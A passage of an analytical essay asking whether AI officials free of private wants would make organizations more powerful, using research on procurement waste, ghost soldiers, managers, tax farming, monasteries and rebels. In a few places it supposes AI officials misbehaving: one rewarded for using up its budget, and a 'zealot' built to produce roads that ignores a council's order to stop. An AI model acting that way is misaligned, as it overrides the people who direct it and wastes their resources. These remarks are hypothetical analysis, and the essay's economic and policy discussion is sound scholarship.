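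A buyer who pays a high price may be corrupt or just bad at buying. To tell the two apart, the study used the arrival of Consip, a central purchasing agency that Italy set up in 2000. Consip negotiated prices with suppliers, and public bodies could buy at those prices or keep buying on their own.

Suppose two offices each pay €520 for a printer that Consip offers for €400. In the first, nobody has compared prices. In the second, the supplier pays €60 of the price back to the official who signs the order. The first office would save €120 and some paperwork by switching to Consip. The official in the second would lose his €60, so he has a reason to keep his supplier and say that Consip's printers don't suit his office. If the bodies that overpay most are also the most likely to switch, their overpayment is probably passive, like the first office's. Economists call this a revealed-preference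 argument because it infers what people want from what they choose.

Bandiera and colleagues concluded from the pattern of switching that 83 percent of the estimated waste was passive, which leaves 17 percent as active.

According to FREE Policy Briefs, a series of research summaries, the same authors estimated that public buyers would spend 21 percent less if they all paid as little as the buyers at the tenth percentile of prices. The saving could be 1.6 to 2.1 percent of Italy's GDP each year. If 83 percent of this saving is also passive waste, a body that spends €100 million on such goods wastes €21 million, of which about €17.4 million is passive and €3.6 million is active.

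Suppose that body hands its purchasing to an AI. If the AI takes no bribes but knows no more about prices than the officials did, it saves €3.6 million. If it is an expert buyer, it can also save much of the other €17.4 million. It could do that even if it had private wants and kept the €3.6 million for itself. Most of the gain would therefore come from the AI's competence, not its lack of private wants.

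Competence would not remove all the passive waste either. Prat and colleagues give red tape as an example, and an AI buyer would have to fill in the same forms. It might also have no reason to look for lower prices, for instance if its designers had rewarded it for using up the budget.

### How far the Italian split can be trusted

The revealed-preference argument assumes that buyers could choose whether to use Consip, and some had less choice than others. Lotti and Spagnolo (2022), in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, report that the central administration had to use Consip from 2000 to 2002, while other bodies could choose. The central administration also paid the highest prices. If a ministry switched because the rules required it, the switch is weak evidence of whether anyone there had been taking bribes. But the rule was easy to avoid, since a buyer could claim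 that Consip's products did not meet its needs. In the part of the data that Lotti and Spagnolo used, ministries still made 47 percent of their purchases elsewhere after Consip had entered the market.

A buyer who overpays because comparing prices is dull is a harder case for the diversion argument. The waste gives him leisure, which is a form of private consumption. But he would happily switch to Consip, because ordering from an existing agreement is even less work, so the test would count his overspending as passive. An AI that doesn't mind comparing prices would remove this waste as well. If Italy had many such buyers, private benefit accounted for more than 17 percent of the waste.

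Lotti and Spagnolo used the same data to study offices that did not buy from Consip. After Consip entered a market, the prices these offices paid fell by 17.7 percent on average. Prices did not seem to rise again when a Consip agreement expired, as they should have if the offices had only been using Consip's offer as a threat in negotiations. Lotti and Spagnolo think the offices learned from Consip what a reasonable price was. Most of the saving came from less competent buyers and from complicated goods such as laptops and projectors, since almost any buyer can find out the price of a simple good such as paper without Consip's help.

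This supports the view that much of the waste was passive, because the same buyers, with the same motives, paid less once they knew more. But Lotti and Spagnolo note that a public price can also discourage corruption, since an official who pays far more than Consip will attract suspicion. Some of the 17.7 percent may be bribes that officials no longer dared to take.

Other research also suggests that buyers' skill affects what they pay. *Decentralization and Public Procurement Performance*, which uses European contract notices to study Italian purchasing, finds that decentralized buyers get smaller discounts only where procurement officials have weak skills. In France, only 39 percent of contracting authorities' staff have qualifications specific to public purchasing, according to research cited in FREE Policy Briefs. Lotti and Spagnolo cite a study of Italian medical devices in which publishing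 reference prices lowered what less competent buyers paid but raised what more competent buyers paid. Perhaps some good negotiators had been paying less than the reference price and stopped trying to once they saw it.

The split might also look different for other kinds of purchase. The statistical agency's survey covered goods that are easy to compare, which makes it hard to hide a bribe in the price. Building work and services leave more room for favours. *Politicians on Corporate Boards and the Cost of Public Procurement* (Baránek and Titl, 2024) found that Czech public contracts cost more when political parties had ties to the contractors' boards, with no corresponding gain in quality. Somebody presumably benefits from the higher prices, though it may be the contractor or the party rather than the official who signs the contract.

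A more recent Italian figure comes from refuse collection, where the competition authority intervened between 2023 and 2025 against contracts awarded directly to a chosen firm without adequate justification. MLex's *Italian waste-management interventions potentially saved €120m, study finds* (2026) reports that these interventions could cut collection and transport costs by 20 percent and increase the amount of separately sorted waste by about 16 percent, so the higher costs apparently did not reflect better service. But the 20 percent is a potential saving, and it does not separate losses due to favoritism, such as a mayor helping a friend's company, from losses due to a mayor's failure to organize a tender.

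### Why the figures cannot be averaged

These results can't be combined into one percentage and used as the share *c* that members consume in the growth calculation, because they are shares of different things. The Ugandan grant made up 23 percent of government spending on primary education. If 87 percent of it went missing, the loss was about 20 percent of that spending, before counting the ghost teachers. The Italian figure of 21 percent covers purchases of standard goods and excludes wages. Some measures of corruption are not shares of an organization's budget. A VoxEU column on corruption in developing countries cites a survey in which Ugandan firms put their bribes at about 8 percent of their costs. An official who takes such a bribe gains privately, but the firm pays for it, so his office may have as much to spend as before.

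Researchers also choose which programmes to study, and programmes with a suspicious reputation probably attract more of them than programmes that work well. An average of published figures would therefore tend to be too high for organizations in general. Reinikka and Svensson picked the school grant partly because it gave local officials an opportunity to capture money, and anecdotes had already suggested that little public support was reaching schools. Andersen and colleagues studied countries that depend heavily on aid. On the other hand, Reinikka and Svensson say that similar surveys in other African countries found that Uganda was not a special case. Each method also misses some kinds of private benefit; a survey of grants, for example, cannot detect officials who leave work early.

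The losses in these figures also have different mixes of causes. The Ugandan losses include political spending, the Indonesian ones may include honest mistakes, and most of the Italian waste seems to have benefited nobody in the office. Only the aid estimate comes close to isolating private wealth, and it covers just the part that went to offshore banks.

Measured losses in poorly monitored organizations range from about 7.5 percent of foreign aid, to about 28 percent of spending on rarely audited village roads, to 87 percent of a Ugandan grant that few of its intended recipients knew about. Officials probably consumed well under 87 percent of that grant, since so much of the money seems to have gone into politics. In better monitored organizations, the Italian data suggest that active waste takes about 4 percent of spending on standard goods. Leisure, excess staff and favours in more complicated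 contracts would add to that, but none of these studies measures how much.

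## Whether private benefit limits an organization's power

How much officials weaken their organizations by keeping money for themselves depends partly on where next year's money comes from. Knowing the exact amount they keep would therefore not be enough to measure the effect.

Some organizations get a budget that a sponsor sets each year. If a council gives its roads office €4 million a year and the office's head keeps a quarter of it, €3 million is left for everything else. An AI head who kept nothing would have the whole €4 million, a third more. But the office gains that third only once. If the council raises the budget by 2 percent a year, the money available to the office grows by 2 percent a year under either head, so the AI's office stays a third ahead.

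An organization that lives on its own returns loses more, because money that a member consumes this year earns nothing next year. By the earlier growth formula, *r*(1 − *c*), an organization that earns a 10 percent return and whose members consume a quarter of that return grows 7.5 percent a year. After 50 years it is 37 times its starting size, compared with 117 times if its members consumed nothing. But the organization without consumption takes between twelve and thirteen years to get a third ahead, a lead that the AI's roads office has from the first day.

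Both governments and companies can be on either side of this divide. An army that conquers a province can tax it and pay for a larger army, so its losses compound. A company that pays out all its profit and asks shareholders for new money each year is in the same position as the roads office. A bureau can also move to the other side by spending its savings on campaigning for a larger budget.

The *c* in the formula is private benefit as a share of the return, which can be much larger than private benefit as a share of spending. A company with €100 million in sales and €90 million in costs has €10 million to reinvest. Suppose €3.6 million of those costs is private benefit, which is 4 percent of spending, about the rate of active waste in Italian purchasing. Without it the company would have had €13.6 million to reinvest, so its members are consuming 26 percent of the return. If costs were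 only €50 million, private benefit at 4 percent of spending would take less than 4 percent of the return. Petty theft therefore slows a supermarket with thin margins much more than it slows a very profitable software company.

These calculations assume that the money would otherwise have been available to the organization, that members would work just as hard without private benefit, and that the return stays the same as the organization grows. Each assumption fails in some of the cases below.

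### Soldiers who existed only on paper

Armies are useful for studying lost power because an enemy tests their strength directly. When Islamic State attacked the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, 25,000 soldiers and police should have been defending it. Local officials put the real number at 10,000 at best, according to ARY News. Al Arabiya's *Probe uncovers 50,000 ‘ghost soldiers’* (2014) reports that, a few months later, an investigation by the new prime minister, Haidar al-Abadi, found 50,000 fictitious names in four military units, the equivalent of almost four full divisions.

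Asharq Al-Awsat explains that ghost soldiers were men on the payroll who gave their officers part of their salary in exchange for not having to report for duty. UPI (2014) quotes an accountant at a base south of Baghdad who put a ghost soldier's salary at about $800 a month, of which about $400 went to officers. If that was typical of all 50,000 ghost soldiers, the government was spending $480 million a year on their salaries.

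The army probably lost more power than it would have from losing the money alone. A general who knows he has 10,000 men in Mosul can ask for reinforcements or withdraw, but if he wrongly thinks he has 25,000, he may do neither until the attack begins.

But a full garrison might have fled too. After the defeat, commanders blamed civilian leaders for a lack of guidance and money, while civilian leaders blamed commanders for corruption and absenteeism. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) concluded that both were right, but that the main cause of the collapse was the deeply flawed relationship between them. The prime minister had sole, unchecked control of the army, which had become sectarian.

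American auditors documented in detail a similar problem in the Afghan forces that collapsed in August 2021. The Biden administration had repeatedly said that about 300,000 trained Afghans were ready to fight. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the American watchdog for spending in Afghanistan, cites a former Afghan finance minister who thought only 40,000 to 50,000 troops were available. Task & Purpose reports a provincial governor's estimate of 50,000 to 100,000 and adds that SIGAR could not give a definitive figure. Many of the missing men were real soldiers who had deserted or surrendered by then, rather than ghosts.

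The payroll system was little help. On 14 August, the day before the government fell, it listed 112,924 police officers and showed 93.5 percent of them as present for duty, although the Taliban had held about half the country's districts since late July. SIGAR's earlier audit of army salaries, *DOD'S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), found 7,100 duplicate identity numbers in 175,195 records and an enlistment date of 2050 for one soldier. The auditors questioned $232 million of payments made in less than two years. Some of this may have been bad bookkeeping, which would make it passive waste.

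Ghost soldiers also brought in money, because the American government used the inflated troop numbers to decide how much to spend on Afghan salaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog warns of massive taxpayer waste for Afghan ‘ghost’ soldiers*. An honest count would have cut the payroll budget, so the officers who stole the salaries were not necessarily taking money that their units could have spent on something else. Task & Purpose reports that official strength fell by 10 percent when a new system removed 42,000 non-existent soldiers from the rolls. The number of real soldiers did not change, and the army would have become stronger only if someone had used the savings to recruit more.

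Other kinds of theft did more damage than the value of the stolen goods suggests. SIGAR cites a Reuters investigation reporting that eight in ten Afghan soldiers had sold their ammunition for personal profit, including to the Taliban. Sales to the Taliban strengthened the enemy as well as depleting the army's supplies, whereas a roads office whose head sells its asphalt loses only the asphalt.

The measures against theft also delayed purchases. In 2015, after a $200 million fuel scandal, President Ashraf Ghani moved large government purchases to a new central authority. Contracts for food and fuel were then often months late, and sometimes a year. The defence ministry awarded 49 of the 108 contracts it had planned for 2018 and 2019. Officials who never stole would not need controls against theft, and no measurement of theft includes the delays those controls cause. This supports the diversion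 argument, because an AI without private wants could spare the organization both the theft and some of the delays. The organization would still need other controls, since an honest buyer can order the wrong fuel.

It's hard to say how much theft contributed to the defeat. SIGAR lists corruption as one of eight underlying causes, along with short advisory tours and an air force that depended on foreign mechanics. It lists the American decision to withdraw first among six immediate causes. The Afghan and Iraqi cases show that private benefit can leave an army much weaker than its budget implies, but they do not show that either army would have won without it.

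### Managers who want a quiet life

Managers can also restrain an organization by avoiding work they dislike. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied how American managers behaved when they had less to fear from hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. In the 1980s and early 1990s, thirty states passed laws that made such takeovers harder. If managers had been eager to expand their companies, the companies should have grown once the laws protected managers from takeovers.

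Each law covered companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company's managers gained protection, although both factories faced the same local economy.

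Protected companies became less likely to open or buy new plants, with the yearly rate falling by about 2 percentage points from nearly 7 percent. They also became less likely to close or sell old ones, by about 2 points from about 9 percent. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the study found no significant change in the companies' size. Productivity fell, and wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and about 4 percent for white-collar staff.

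Bertrand and Mullainathan think the managers were avoiding difficult decisions. Closing a plant may require a manager to face a union and dismiss people he knows, and opening one requires him to find a good project and learn about a new market. He may have paid higher wages to reduce conflict with his staff.

This is private consumption, since the managers enjoyed easier work at the shareholders' expense, and it did slow expansion. An AI that didn't mind confronting a union would presumably open more plants, but it would also close more, so the company might become more productive without becoming larger.

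Higher productivity could still make the company larger over time. Return on capital fell by about 0.8 percentage points after the laws, although this result nearly disappeared in one of the checks. Over 50 years, a company that reinvests everything grows to about 117 times its starting size at a 10 percent return, but to about 81 times at 9.2 percent. The data end in 1995, only a few years after most of the laws passed, which is too soon to observe such a difference.

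One result points the other way: the number of people working in head offices and similar establishments rose by roughly 10 percent. Bertrand and Mullainathan call this the only active empire building they found. The figures come from just four years of census data and are less certain than the rest, but they fit the claim, which Wyckoff also cites, that managers hire excess staff for power and prestige.

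### Private reward as a source of growth

In other organizations, members help the organization grow because they expect to gain from its growth. Governments from the Roman empire to the French monarchy sold "tax farmers" the right to collect taxes and keep some or all of the money. Taxpayers hated the tax farmers, but the arrangement gave these collectors a strong reason to find untaxed wealth.

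Khan, Khwaja and Olken, in *Tax Farming Redux*, tested a modern version of tax farming in Punjab, Pakistan. The province's property tax department has 482 local units, each with a team of three officials. The researchers randomly chose 218 units for bonus schemes and left the others on ordinary salaries. On average, a team with a bonus received 30 percent of what it collected above a forecast based on past revenue, and many officials at least doubled their pay.

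After two years, revenue was about 10 percent higher in the areas with bonuses than in the others, having grown 46 percent faster. Under the scheme that rewarded only revenue, it grew 64 percent faster, and the scheme brought the government considerably more than the bonuses cost.

Bribes went up too. If a shop owner owes 10,000 rupees in tax and an official takes a bribe to record only 4,000, the team loses the 1,800 rupees that the bonus scheme would have paid it for collecting the other 6,000. The bribe has to rise by about 1,800 rupees to make up for this. Some owners will pay the larger bribe, while others will decide to pay the tax instead.

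The survey of taxpayers found both reactions. A small number of properties, mostly valuable ones, began to be taxed at roughly the correct amount, which accounts for the extra revenue. Most owners paid no more tax, but they said the going rate for a bribe had risen by about a third. The officials gained from bonuses and probably from bribes, and the state still collected more money. If the government had banned the bonuses to reduce private benefit, it would have lost revenue.

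The state would have gained even more from collectors who assessed every property correctly and wanted nothing in return. The bonus partly pays for effort, and an AI collector would save the state that money. But the part of the bonus that an official needs before he will do the work is not a rent, just as the clerk's salary is not, so this is not the kind of saving the diversion argument is about.

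A simple model shows the difference between taking reward away from people and replacing them with workers who don't need it. Suppose people work only for a share *c* of the return, and their effort, measured from 0 to 1, equals that share. The organization earns *rc* and keeps 1 − *c* of it, so it grows at the rate *rc*(1 − *c*). This rate is highest, at *r*/4, when *c* is one half. With workers who give full effort for no share of the return, the organization would grow at *r*.

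The table uses a return of 10 percent and compares this model with the earlier one, in which people always give full effort.

| Share that members consume | Growth with full effort | Size after 50 years | Growth when effort equals the share | Size after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 117 | 0% | 1 |
| 25% | 7.5% | 37 | 1.9% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5% | 11.5 | 2.5% | 3.4 |
| 75% | 2.5% | 3.4 | 1.9% | 2.5 |

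If effort depends on reward in this way, a reformer who cuts the members' share from 50 to 25 percent slows the organization's growth. Private benefit doesn't restrain the organization at that point, because without it there would be less to divert. But the need to pay for effort is a severe restraint, and AI workers would remove it, raising growth from 2.5 to 10 percent.

The model underestimates how much people work without a private share, since most employees do some work out of pride, habit or concern for the result. Suppose they give half their full effort with no private share, and the other half in proportion to the share. Growth is then *r*(1 − *c*²)/2, which is highest when they get no share at all. In general, a small private share speeds up growth only if people would otherwise give less than half of their full effort. If they would give more than half, private benefit restrains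 growth, as premise 2 assumes. Organizations whose members renounce private gain are the natural test of how much effort people give without it.

### Empires and coalitions

Private wants can make an organization larger than its owners would prefer. In a 1986 article, *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow*, the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers have reasons to grow their companies beyond the most profitable size, because a larger company gives them more power and often better pay. This matters most in companies with "free cash flow", the cash left after funding every project worth its cost.

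Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. High oil prices in the 1970s left oil companies with a lot of cash when the industry needed to shrink. Instead of paying it to shareholders, managers kept drilling at returns below the cost of capital and bought companies in retailing and office equipment. His remedy was debt, which forces managers to pay out the cash as interest.

Suppose a company has €100 million in spare cash and can find only projects that return 4 percent, while its shareholders could earn 8 percent elsewhere. A manager who wants to run a larger company invests the money anyway. Replacing this manager with an AI agent faithful to the shareholders would make them richer but reduce the organization's power, because the agent would pay the money out to them and leave the company €100 million smaller.

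Jensen's managers seem very different from those who wanted a quiet life. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest this is partly because earlier research that found signs of empire building looked at acquisitions, and managers who make acquisitions are more likely than others to be empire builders. Their own results describe the average manager of a large manufacturing company, so an ambitious minority in companies with spare cash could still behave as Jensen described. The effect of removing private wants would then depend on which kind of manager the AI replaced.

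Private benefit may also hold an organization together. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue that most states in history were coalitions of powerful people, many of whom could raise an armed following. The coalition kept the peace by giving each of them privileges, such as land or a trading monopoly, that would be worth much less if fighting broke out.

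For example, suppose a warlord earns $10 million a year from a customs post, and rebelling would give him an even chance of $16 million or nothing. Rebellion would bring him $8 million on average, so he will probably leave the government alone. If an honest reformer cuts his customs income to $5 million, rebellion becomes the better gamble, and a reform that saves $5 million may start a war.

Afghanistan offers some support for this. SIGAR describes corruption as, in a sense, "the glue that held the Afghan government together", because the officials who would have had to fight it depended on it for power. When President Ghani refused to hand out jobs and favours in the traditional way, even his own supporters in parliament retaliated by blocking his choices for the cabinet. But corruption also left the army short of soldiers, fuel and cartridges, so it seems to have kept the coalition together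 while making it less able to defend itself.

AI officials would not need lucrative jobs, such as a customs post, to stay loyal, so a ruler who relied on them could stop buying off the human officials they replaced. But he would still have to deal with powerful people outside the administration, who would have lost their reason to support him.

### Refusal and delay

Some officials limit their organization's power without taking anything from it. Examples are a tax inspector who refuses to audit the president's critics and a clerk who keeps moving an illegal order to the bottom of the pile. They act from conscience or judgment, whereas an officer who pockets the pay of ten ghost soldiers limits the organization's power by taking its resources for himself.

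In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracy depends on this kind of resistance. He thinks even an elected government should meet objections and delays from its own officials, because these protect citizens from hasty or tyrannical decisions. Economists, by contrast, usually treat it as a problem when officials don't carry out their superiors' wishes. Livermore worries that algorithms would remove the resistance and concentrate the state's power in a few hands.

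Schneier and Sanders (2025) make a similar argument in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, which discusses the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. They call the size and continuity of the American civil service "ballast", because a president who wants government to behave differently has to persuade or replace tens of thousands of people. If AI systems did the same work, he could change their instructions instead, and a single edit might make a welfare programme start favouring one group over another.

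If they are right, organizations staffed by AI could become more powerful even if human officials had never stolen anything. This increase would also come faster than the increase from compounding, because a ruler would not have to wait twelve years to benefit from obedience.

Self-interest and conscience are hard to separate in practice. A clerk who delays an order because he thinks it is wrong looks much like one who delays it because he wants to go home. In Livermore's example from public purchasing, an official who steers a contract to a relative is corrupt, but contracts can also go to a community that is gaining a place in the political system, and local officials may use them to build alliances against the ruling coalition. A system that stopped all favouritism might also remove this check on the coalition. Livermore still accepts that Albania's plan to give purchasing decisions to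 an AI may be defensible because corruption there is so serious.

Private wants can also make officials more obedient. A civil servant with a mortgage has a reason to carry out an order he thinks is wrong, because his superior can dismiss him. An official who wanted nothing for himself would be harder to bribe but also harder to threaten, so removing private wants would not necessarily make officials easier to command.

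For AI officials, the two restraints are separate design decisions, so a system without private consumption may obey, refuse or pursue an aim of its own. Livermore writes as if an algorithm always obeys, but a developer could train an AI official to refuse certain orders while giving it no use for money. A zealot built to produce more roads might also ignore a council's order to stop.

### Which limit binds first

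An organization can face several limits at once, and removing one helps only if it is the one holding the organization back. For example, a factory short of steel does not produce more cars when its manager stops stealing paint.

The sponsor's demand is often such a limit. In the roads office, once a kilometre cost only €30,000, the budget maximizer had €2 million left over because the council wanted no more than 100 kilometres. If an official had stolen that money, the roads programme would have stayed the same size.

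Customers limit a company's growth much as a council does. Suppose a company earns 10 percent on everything it reinvests until it is 20 times its starting size, after which nobody wants more of its product. It reaches that size in about 31 years if its members consume nothing, and in about 41 if they consume a quarter of the return. Their consumption delays the company by ten years but doesn't change its final size, whereas with unlimited demand it would leave the company about a third as large after 50 years. The delay can still be decisive if a rival takes the market in the meantime.

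Large organizations also lose control of their own staff. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson, who had earlier described expense preference, modelled a company as a pyramid in which each superior directs the same number of subordinates. Only part of each subordinate's work serves his superior's aims, and the losses compound from one level to the next.

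Suppose each superior has five subordinates and nine tenths of their work serves his aims. In a company with seven levels, the 15,625 people at the bottom are six steps below the head, so about 53 percent of their work (0.9 to the sixth power) serves the head's aims. Each new level multiplies the workforce at the bottom by 5 but useful work by only 4.5, so a unit of useful work costs about 11 percent more. At some point, another level costs more than it brings in, and the company stops growing.

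Small improvements in control therefore matter a great deal. If 99 percent of the work served the superior's aims, each new level would raise costs by only about 1 percent. The company could add ten levels for roughly the cost increase that one level used to bring, and each would multiply its workforce by five. This may help explain why Patel, as well as Hadfield and Koh, expect such large effects on the size of firms. Better control would probably matter much more than recovering stolen money.

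But only part of the loss of control comes from private wants. Williamson also relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which each person copied the previous person's drawing. After eighteen copies, an owl had become a recognizable cat, though none of the people copying it had anything to gain from the change.

Fear can distort information in the same way. Khalid Payenda, the former finance minister who doubted the troop numbers, told the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, that nobody wanted to anger President Ghani, even with the truth. In the interview, which SIGAR quotes, he said people hid problems from Ghani and hoped to fix them first. The last police chief of Wardak province told SIGAR that the ministry's strategy had been impossible to carry out, "so we had to lie to them". The ministry lost touch with its own police because of those lies, and the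 chief doesn't mention gaining any money from them.

Suppose private wants account for a quarter of the loss at each level of Williamson's company. Without them, 92.5 percent of a subordinate's work would serve his superior's aims instead of 90 percent. The useful share of work at the bottom would rise from 53 to about 63 percent, but more than a third would still be lost. To recover the rest, AI subagents would have to understand their instructions, pass them on accurately and report their own failures. Subagents that wanted nothing for themselves could still do all of this badly.

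## Human organizations whose members give up private gain

Monks, some revolutionaries and certain officials have worked hard for organizations that let them keep very little. They are the closest human equivalent to subagents without private consumption. If the diversion argument is right, their organizations should have gained power unusually fast. Plato made the best-known early case for rulers without property, but his reason was to make their power safe for everyone else.

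### Plato's guardians and Aristotle's reply

The ideal city in Plato's *Republic* depends on a class of armed guardians, who also supply its rulers. Plato worries that they might attack the other citizens, as badly trained sheepdogs attack the flock. To prevent this, he relies first on education and second on poverty. Guardians have no land, private house or locked storeroom, and they may not even touch gold or silver. They eat together, and the other citizens give them just enough food for the year. Plato argues that if they had their own land and money, they would become farmers and householders, and enemies of the other citizens instead of allies.

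The guardians therefore receive their upkeep but no rent. But Plato worries more about what the organization takes from other people to satisfy its officials' wants than about what the officials might take from the organization. Soldiers who hope for loot give their army a reason to invade its neighbours that an army of guardians lacks. Removing private wants can stop members from diverting an organization's resources, but it can also remove a motive for acquiring them.

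Plato thought poverty would help his city in war. When another speaker asks how a city without money could fight a rich one, Socrates answers that it could offer a third city an alliance and all the spoils, which the guardians have no use for. He thinks few cities would choose to fight the guardians when they could join them against a rich and weaker enemy. But the guardians stop enlarging the city once further growth would threaten its unity. The city's collective goal therefore has a stopping point, and the city can be strong without growing indefinitely. This amounts to rejecting premise 5 of the diversion argument.

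Aristotle replied in the second book of his *Politics* that people take least care of what belongs to everybody, since each expects the others to look after it. If he was right, a community without private property would replace some private consumption with passive waste. He also observed that people who share property quarrel more than people who own it separately. He thought the guardians would be like a garrison occupying their own city.

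Aristotle made a more relevant point when discussing Phaleas, another reformer, who wanted citizens to have equal estates. He wrote that people commit the greatest crimes out of excess, not need, and that nobody becomes a tyrant to escape the cold. A guardian who never touches gold can still want glory or command. Plato himself rewarded good guardians with honours in life and a splendid burial. He also expected the arrangement to fail eventually, when guardians would divide up the land and enslave the people they had protected.

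Neither philosopher had a real city of this kind to study. Sparta came closest, with its shared meals and its traditional ban on gold and silver money. Aristotle reported that its chief magistrates, some of whom were very poor, took bribes.

### Monks who grew rich

Monasteries kept something close to Plato's rule for centuries. In 1098, monks left an abbey in Burgundy to follow the Rule of Saint Benedict more strictly, and their new house at Cîteaux became the first of the Cistercian order. Monks in other orders also owned nothing individually, but many of their abbeys were rich and the monks lived comfortably on common property. The early Cistercian statutes therefore restricted the abbeys too. Abbeys were to live by the monks' own labour, without income from rents, serfs, mills or tithes (the tenth of the harvest that farmers owed the Church).

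Cistercian monks spent much of the day in prayer, so lay brothers did most of the farming. The lay brothers took vows but had no say in running the abbey. They worked on large outlying farms called granges in return for food, clothing and a place in the community. By the middle of the twelfth century the order had more than 300 abbeys, and in 1152 its governing assembly tried to ban new ones. English Cistercians became major wool producers and sold to merchants from Flanders and Italy.

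The earlier growth formula shows why such an estate might outgrow its neighbours. If a baron and an abbey each earn 4 percent a year on their land, but the baron's household consumes three quarters of the return and the monks consume one quarter, the baron's estate grows by 1 percent a year and the abbey's by 3 percent. After a century, the baron's estate is 2.7 times its original size, and the abbey's is 19 times. The abbey also doesn't have to provide dowries or divide its land among heirs.

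Constance Berman, a historian of medieval farming, studied the records of 43 monasteries for *Medieval Agriculture, the Southern French Countryside, and the Early Cistercians* (1986). She found that the Cistercians in southern France had mostly acquired land that people already farmed, although in the order's own tradition the monks had cleared a wilderness by hand. They often bought the land bit by bit and joined scattered plots into compact granges. They also profited from livestock, the lay brothers' cheap labour and a papal exemption from tithes.

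That exemption could be worth a great deal. If a farm's harvest is worth 100 and seed and workers' keep cost 60, an ordinary farmer who pays 10 in tithes has 30 left, while an exempt abbey has 40, a third more, even if its monks give up no comforts. Berman's evidence that the monks steadily bought land fits the idea that they invested their savings in it, but it can't separate the effects of frugality, good management and legal privilege.

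Frugality also brought in gifts. Landowners gave the monks land in return for prayers, and probably valued the prayers of strict monks more than those of lax ones. An organization whose members visibly take nothing for themselves may get more from its sponsors, on top of what it saves.

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–1905), the German sociologist Max Weber made the classic argument that self-denial produces wealth. The Puritans he described thought hard work was a religious duty and distrusted spending on pleasure. A Puritan merchant who worked all day and wouldn't buy a carriage had little to do with his profits except put them back into the business. Weber called this an "ascetic compulsion to save". Historians still dispute how much this saving contributed to capitalism, but the mechanism is the same as in the diversion argument.

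Weber also thought the mechanism undermined itself. He quoted John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion made people hard-working and thrifty, and therefore rich, and that riches then weakened their religion. Weber saw the same cycle in monasteries, which needed repeated reforms as wealth weakened their discipline. The Cistercians gradually accepted the rents and mills they had once refused, and later leased many granges to tenants. Luxury was one reason, and another was that lay brothers became harder to recruit, especially after the Black Death.

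If the monks in the example begin to consume three quarters of the return after their first century, the abbey's growth falls to the baron's 1 percent. Consumption now limits the abbey's growth too, but an abbey that started equal to the baron's estate remains about seven times as large. This kind of decline requires members who can learn to enjoy wealth, or new members who join because the organization is rich.

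### The Templars

The Knights Templar combined a monk's vows with a soldier's work. A few knights founded the order in Jerusalem in about 1119 to protect pilgrims. A Templar owned nothing, and under the order's rules a brother who died with hidden money lost his right to a Christian burial. Donors gave the order farms and houses across western Europe, and the income supported castles and soldiers in the Holy Land. The order also stored valuables, made loans and moved money for kings. The French kings kept their treasury at its Paris house for much of the thirteenth century.

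The Templars lost their main purpose in 1291, when Acre, the crusaders' last major city in the Holy Land, fell. Philip IV of France, who was short of money and in debt to the order, had its members in his kingdom arrested for heresy on 13 October 1307. Many confessed under torture. Pope Clement V dissolved the order in 1312 and assigned most of its property to the Hospitallers, another military order.

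Historians disagree about how much Philip wanted the money and how much he believed the charges. Wealth alone can't explain the outcome, because the Hospitallers were also rich and survived. They were conquering the island of Rhodes at the time, which gave them their own territory and a visible task. The growth formula treats whatever members don't consume as safe, but the Templars' fate shows that a king can seize it. The Templars had resources, which are one part of organizational power, but in France they couldn't get results against resistance. Henry VIII took the English Cistercians' land in the 1530s with much less trouble than Philip had.

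### Investors and consumers

Rebel movements must also persuade people to give up comfort, and often safety, for a common goal. In *Inside Rebellion*, Weinstein divides their recruits into investors, who accept hardship now for rewards that may come later, and consumers, who want rewards soon. Recruits know which type they are, but leaders don't, because someone who joins to loot can claim to be fighting for freedom too.

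What a leader can offer affects who joins. A leader with drug money or a foreign patron can pay at once, which attracts consumers. A leader who can offer only promises attracts people who care about the cause or trust him because they share his ethnicity, religion or ideology. In an earlier article, *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, Weinstein described the result as a "resource curse" in which rich groups fill up with opportunists who have little commitment to long-term goals.

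He drew on interviews with nearly 200 fighters and civilians in three countries. Uganda's National Resistance Army, which fought from 1981 to 1986, organized around ethnic ties. Villagers elected councils that found recruits, supplied food and reported soldiers who misbehaved. Commanders punished those soldiers. Renamo, in Mozambique, had a foreign patron, and its fighters robbed, abducted and mutilated civilians.

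Peru offers a closer comparison, because both groups there belonged to the same Maoist movement, the Shining Path. Its national organization recruited through ideology and punished mistakes severely. Its committee in the Upper Huallaga Valley lived off the drug trade and became known for indiscipline. The committee's violence was selective at first and indiscriminate later. But Weinstein writes that the disciplined national organization adopted violence as a strategy for "cleansing the countryside". Its fighters' commitment made them easier to direct but did not make their orders any better. Whether people without private wants are safe to arm, as Plato hoped, therefore depends on what else they want.

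Weinstein argues that rich groups have trouble using their wealth to pursue their goals, because leaders must tolerate looting to keep their members. This supports premise 2 of the diversion argument and adds that easy money can create the private consumption that weakens the group. He also finds that disciplined groups can slide into opportunism if a shock changes their membership, and that they rarely recover. This resembles Weber's account of monasteries.

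Money doesn't always have this effect. The political scientist Paul Staniland studied armed groups in Kashmir. In a passage that Blattman quotes on his blog, Staniland concludes that groups with strong earlier ties can absorb large resources quickly without losing discipline, while groups with weak ties fall into internal conflict.

Weinstein set out to explain violence against civilians, and his cases are weaker evidence about which groups win. The National Resistance Army overthrew Uganda's government. Renamo, despite its many opportunists, fought on until a peace agreement in 1992. The same year, Peruvian police captured the Shining Path's leader, and the movement never took power. Groups that recruit through belief often do so because they have no money, so they may also be short of weapons. Their members may also be less willing to accept a compromise.

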